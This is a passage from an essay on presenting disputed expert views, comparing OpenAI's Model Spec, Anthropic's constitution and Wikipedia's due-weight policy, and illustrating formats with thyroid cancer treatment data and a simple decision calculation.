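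A designer can limit this feedback without hiding the share by giving the date of the survey and not turning a narrow lead into a ranking. Survey organisers can help by asking specialists for their own choice before showing them anyone else's. Publishing a share may also correct a false consensus. Doctors who privately doubt a treatment may keep prescribing it because they think all their colleagues believe in it, and a survey that finds only 47% support could encourage them to stop.

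### What published rules ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Wikipedia have published rules for describing disputes. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the new examples. A user who has previously said they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far courts defer to government agencies. In the approved answer, supporters "describe it as restoring judicial responsibility and checking agency power", while critics expect weaker regulation and more lawsuits. The answer gives both sides roughly equal space and doesn't assign either a number or grade. Users can ask for a one-sided account, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su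 propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI holds factual claims to a stricter standard. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) required that the factual parts of an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". That rule would also cover any claim about what share of experts hold a position. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

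Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Supreme Court example has this weakness. Its rejected answer is openly partisan, so the example doesn't show how to present two sides when one has much better evidence.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses that case more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political topics. This reticence is mainly for disputes where informed people differ over values or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly and avoid false balance. It should also convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but it doesn't have to give a number. Designers still have to decide how to handle disputes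 where the evidence favours one side without settling the question.

Under Wikipedia's due weight policy, editors should cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or other editors. A majority view therefore gets most of the space, a significant minority view gets less, and a view held by only a tiny minority usually gets none outside articles about that view. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't present a flat Earth as a possibility. Editors convey weight through length and wording instead of figures, and they need a source that directly supports any claim that most scientists hold a view.

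| Rules | Weight they rely on | How readers see it | Number required beside each position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Supreme Court example | None | Both sides, in similar space | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Evidence | A plain statement if the evidence is clear, balance if it isn't | No |
| Wikipedia's due-weight policy | Prominence in reliable sources | Space, wording and omission | No |

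These rules could have produced different answers about beta-blockers in 2024, just after a large trial found no benefit for heart attack patients with a preserved ejection fraction. A model that copied the format of OpenAI's example would have given the case for and against routine use. Under Anthropic's approach, the answer would have depended on whether one trial was enough to make the evidence clear. Wikipedia's policy would probably have favoured routine use for longer, because decades of sources supported it, though its editors' preference for recent reviews on medical topics would have shortened the delay.

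### Formats between flat and fully weighted

The smallest change to a flat list is to shuffle it and tell readers that the order is random. If being first adds 10 percentage points to the share of readers who choose a treatment, a fixed order gives all 10 to the same treatment. Shuffling three treatments gives each about 3.3 points on average. Each reader still sees one treatment first, so shuffling spreads the advantage evenly across treatments without removing the effect on any one person. Readers also still can't tell a leading position from a marginal one, which is the main drawback of a flat list.

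Tiers add a coarse ranking, which suits positions whose exact order is uncertain. In the Greek thyroid survey, surveillance led lobectomy by 10.4 points, barely more than the gap's margin of error of about 10 points. A designer could put both in a second tier below total thyroidectomy and lose little information. But tiers can misrepresent how far apart positions are. If the top tier begins at 25%, a position with a 26% share is grouped with one at 90% and separated from one at 24%.

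Probability ranges keep some information about how far apart the probabilities are and show that the estimates are rough. Whether a range is precise enough depends on the decision. The doctor in the earlier example can treat for condition A at once or first order a test with a loss of 2. Treating for A has a loss of 10 if the patient has B and 2 if the patient has C, which has a probability of 0.05. If the range for B is 0.05 to 0.15, treating at once has an expected loss of 0.6 to 1.6, which is always less than the test's, so the doctor should treat. If the range is 0.10 to 0.30, the expected loss is 1.1 to 3.1, and the doctor needs a better estimate or a rule for being cautious. The answer should also explain what the range covers, because the spread of experts' estimates can be much narrower than the real uncertainty if the experts share a mistake.

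Separate labels for evidence and practitioner share prevent readers from taking one for the other. For the woman with the 7 mm thyroid cancer, an answer in alphabetical order could look like this:

| Treatment | Share of 201 Greek endocrinologists who chose it | Position in the 2025 American guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Active surveillance | 31.3% | An option for some patients, based on low-certainty evidence |
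| Lobectomy | 20.9% | The usual first operation, based on moderate-certainty evidence |
| Thermal ablation | 1.0% | An option for selected patients |
| Total thyroidectomy | 46.8% | For patients with a reason to remove the other half |

The patient can see that the most popular treatment in Greece isn't the usual first operation in the American guidelines. A single ranking would have hidden that conflict. But without an overall order, she has to decide how much each column matters. The answer should also explain that "low-certainty" describes the research, not the treatment.

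Another format gives weights only for the factual parts of the dispute and leaves the treatments unranked. For the same patient, the answer could begin with these figures:

- Growth: a Japanese hospital watched 1,235 low-risk patients. In 8.5% of them the tumour grew by 3 mm or more, and none died of the cancer.
- Voice: surgery injured the nerve that controls the voice in 2.0% of patients who had a lobectomy and 4.2% of those who had a total thyroidectomy.
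- The other half of the gland: surgeons in Padua found cancer there in 17.7% of 130 patients, who may not be typical of patients suited to surveillance.

It could then explain which priorities favour each treatment. Surveillance suits someone who wants to avoid surgery and can tolerate knowing they have cancer, while lobectomy suits someone who wants the cancer removed but hopes to keep half the thyroid. Total thyroidectomy suits someone who would rather take hormones for life than face a second operation. This format keeps the numbers that researchers can check and avoids inventing a probability that a given treatment is "best". It is less helpful to readers who want a recommendation, and the designer can still bias the answer by choosing which facts to include.

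The answer can also show how strong a preference would have to be to change the choice. Let S be how bad the patient considers having a lobectomy now, and W how bad she considers years of scans and worry. Suppose that the 8.5% of patients whose tumours grow have the same operation later and the rest never need it. Surveillance then has an average burden of W + 0.085 × S, compared with S for surgery now. She should therefore choose surveillance if W is less than 0.915 × S, meaning that the scans and worry seem less than 91.5% as bad to her as the operation.

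This calculation leaves out the possibility that a later operation would be more extensive. Some patients also choose surgery even if their tumours don't grow. If 30% eventually had the operation, the cutoff would fall to 70%. A patient who considers the scans and worry half as bad as surgery would still do better with surveillance, so she doesn't need to know exactly how many patients have a later operation.
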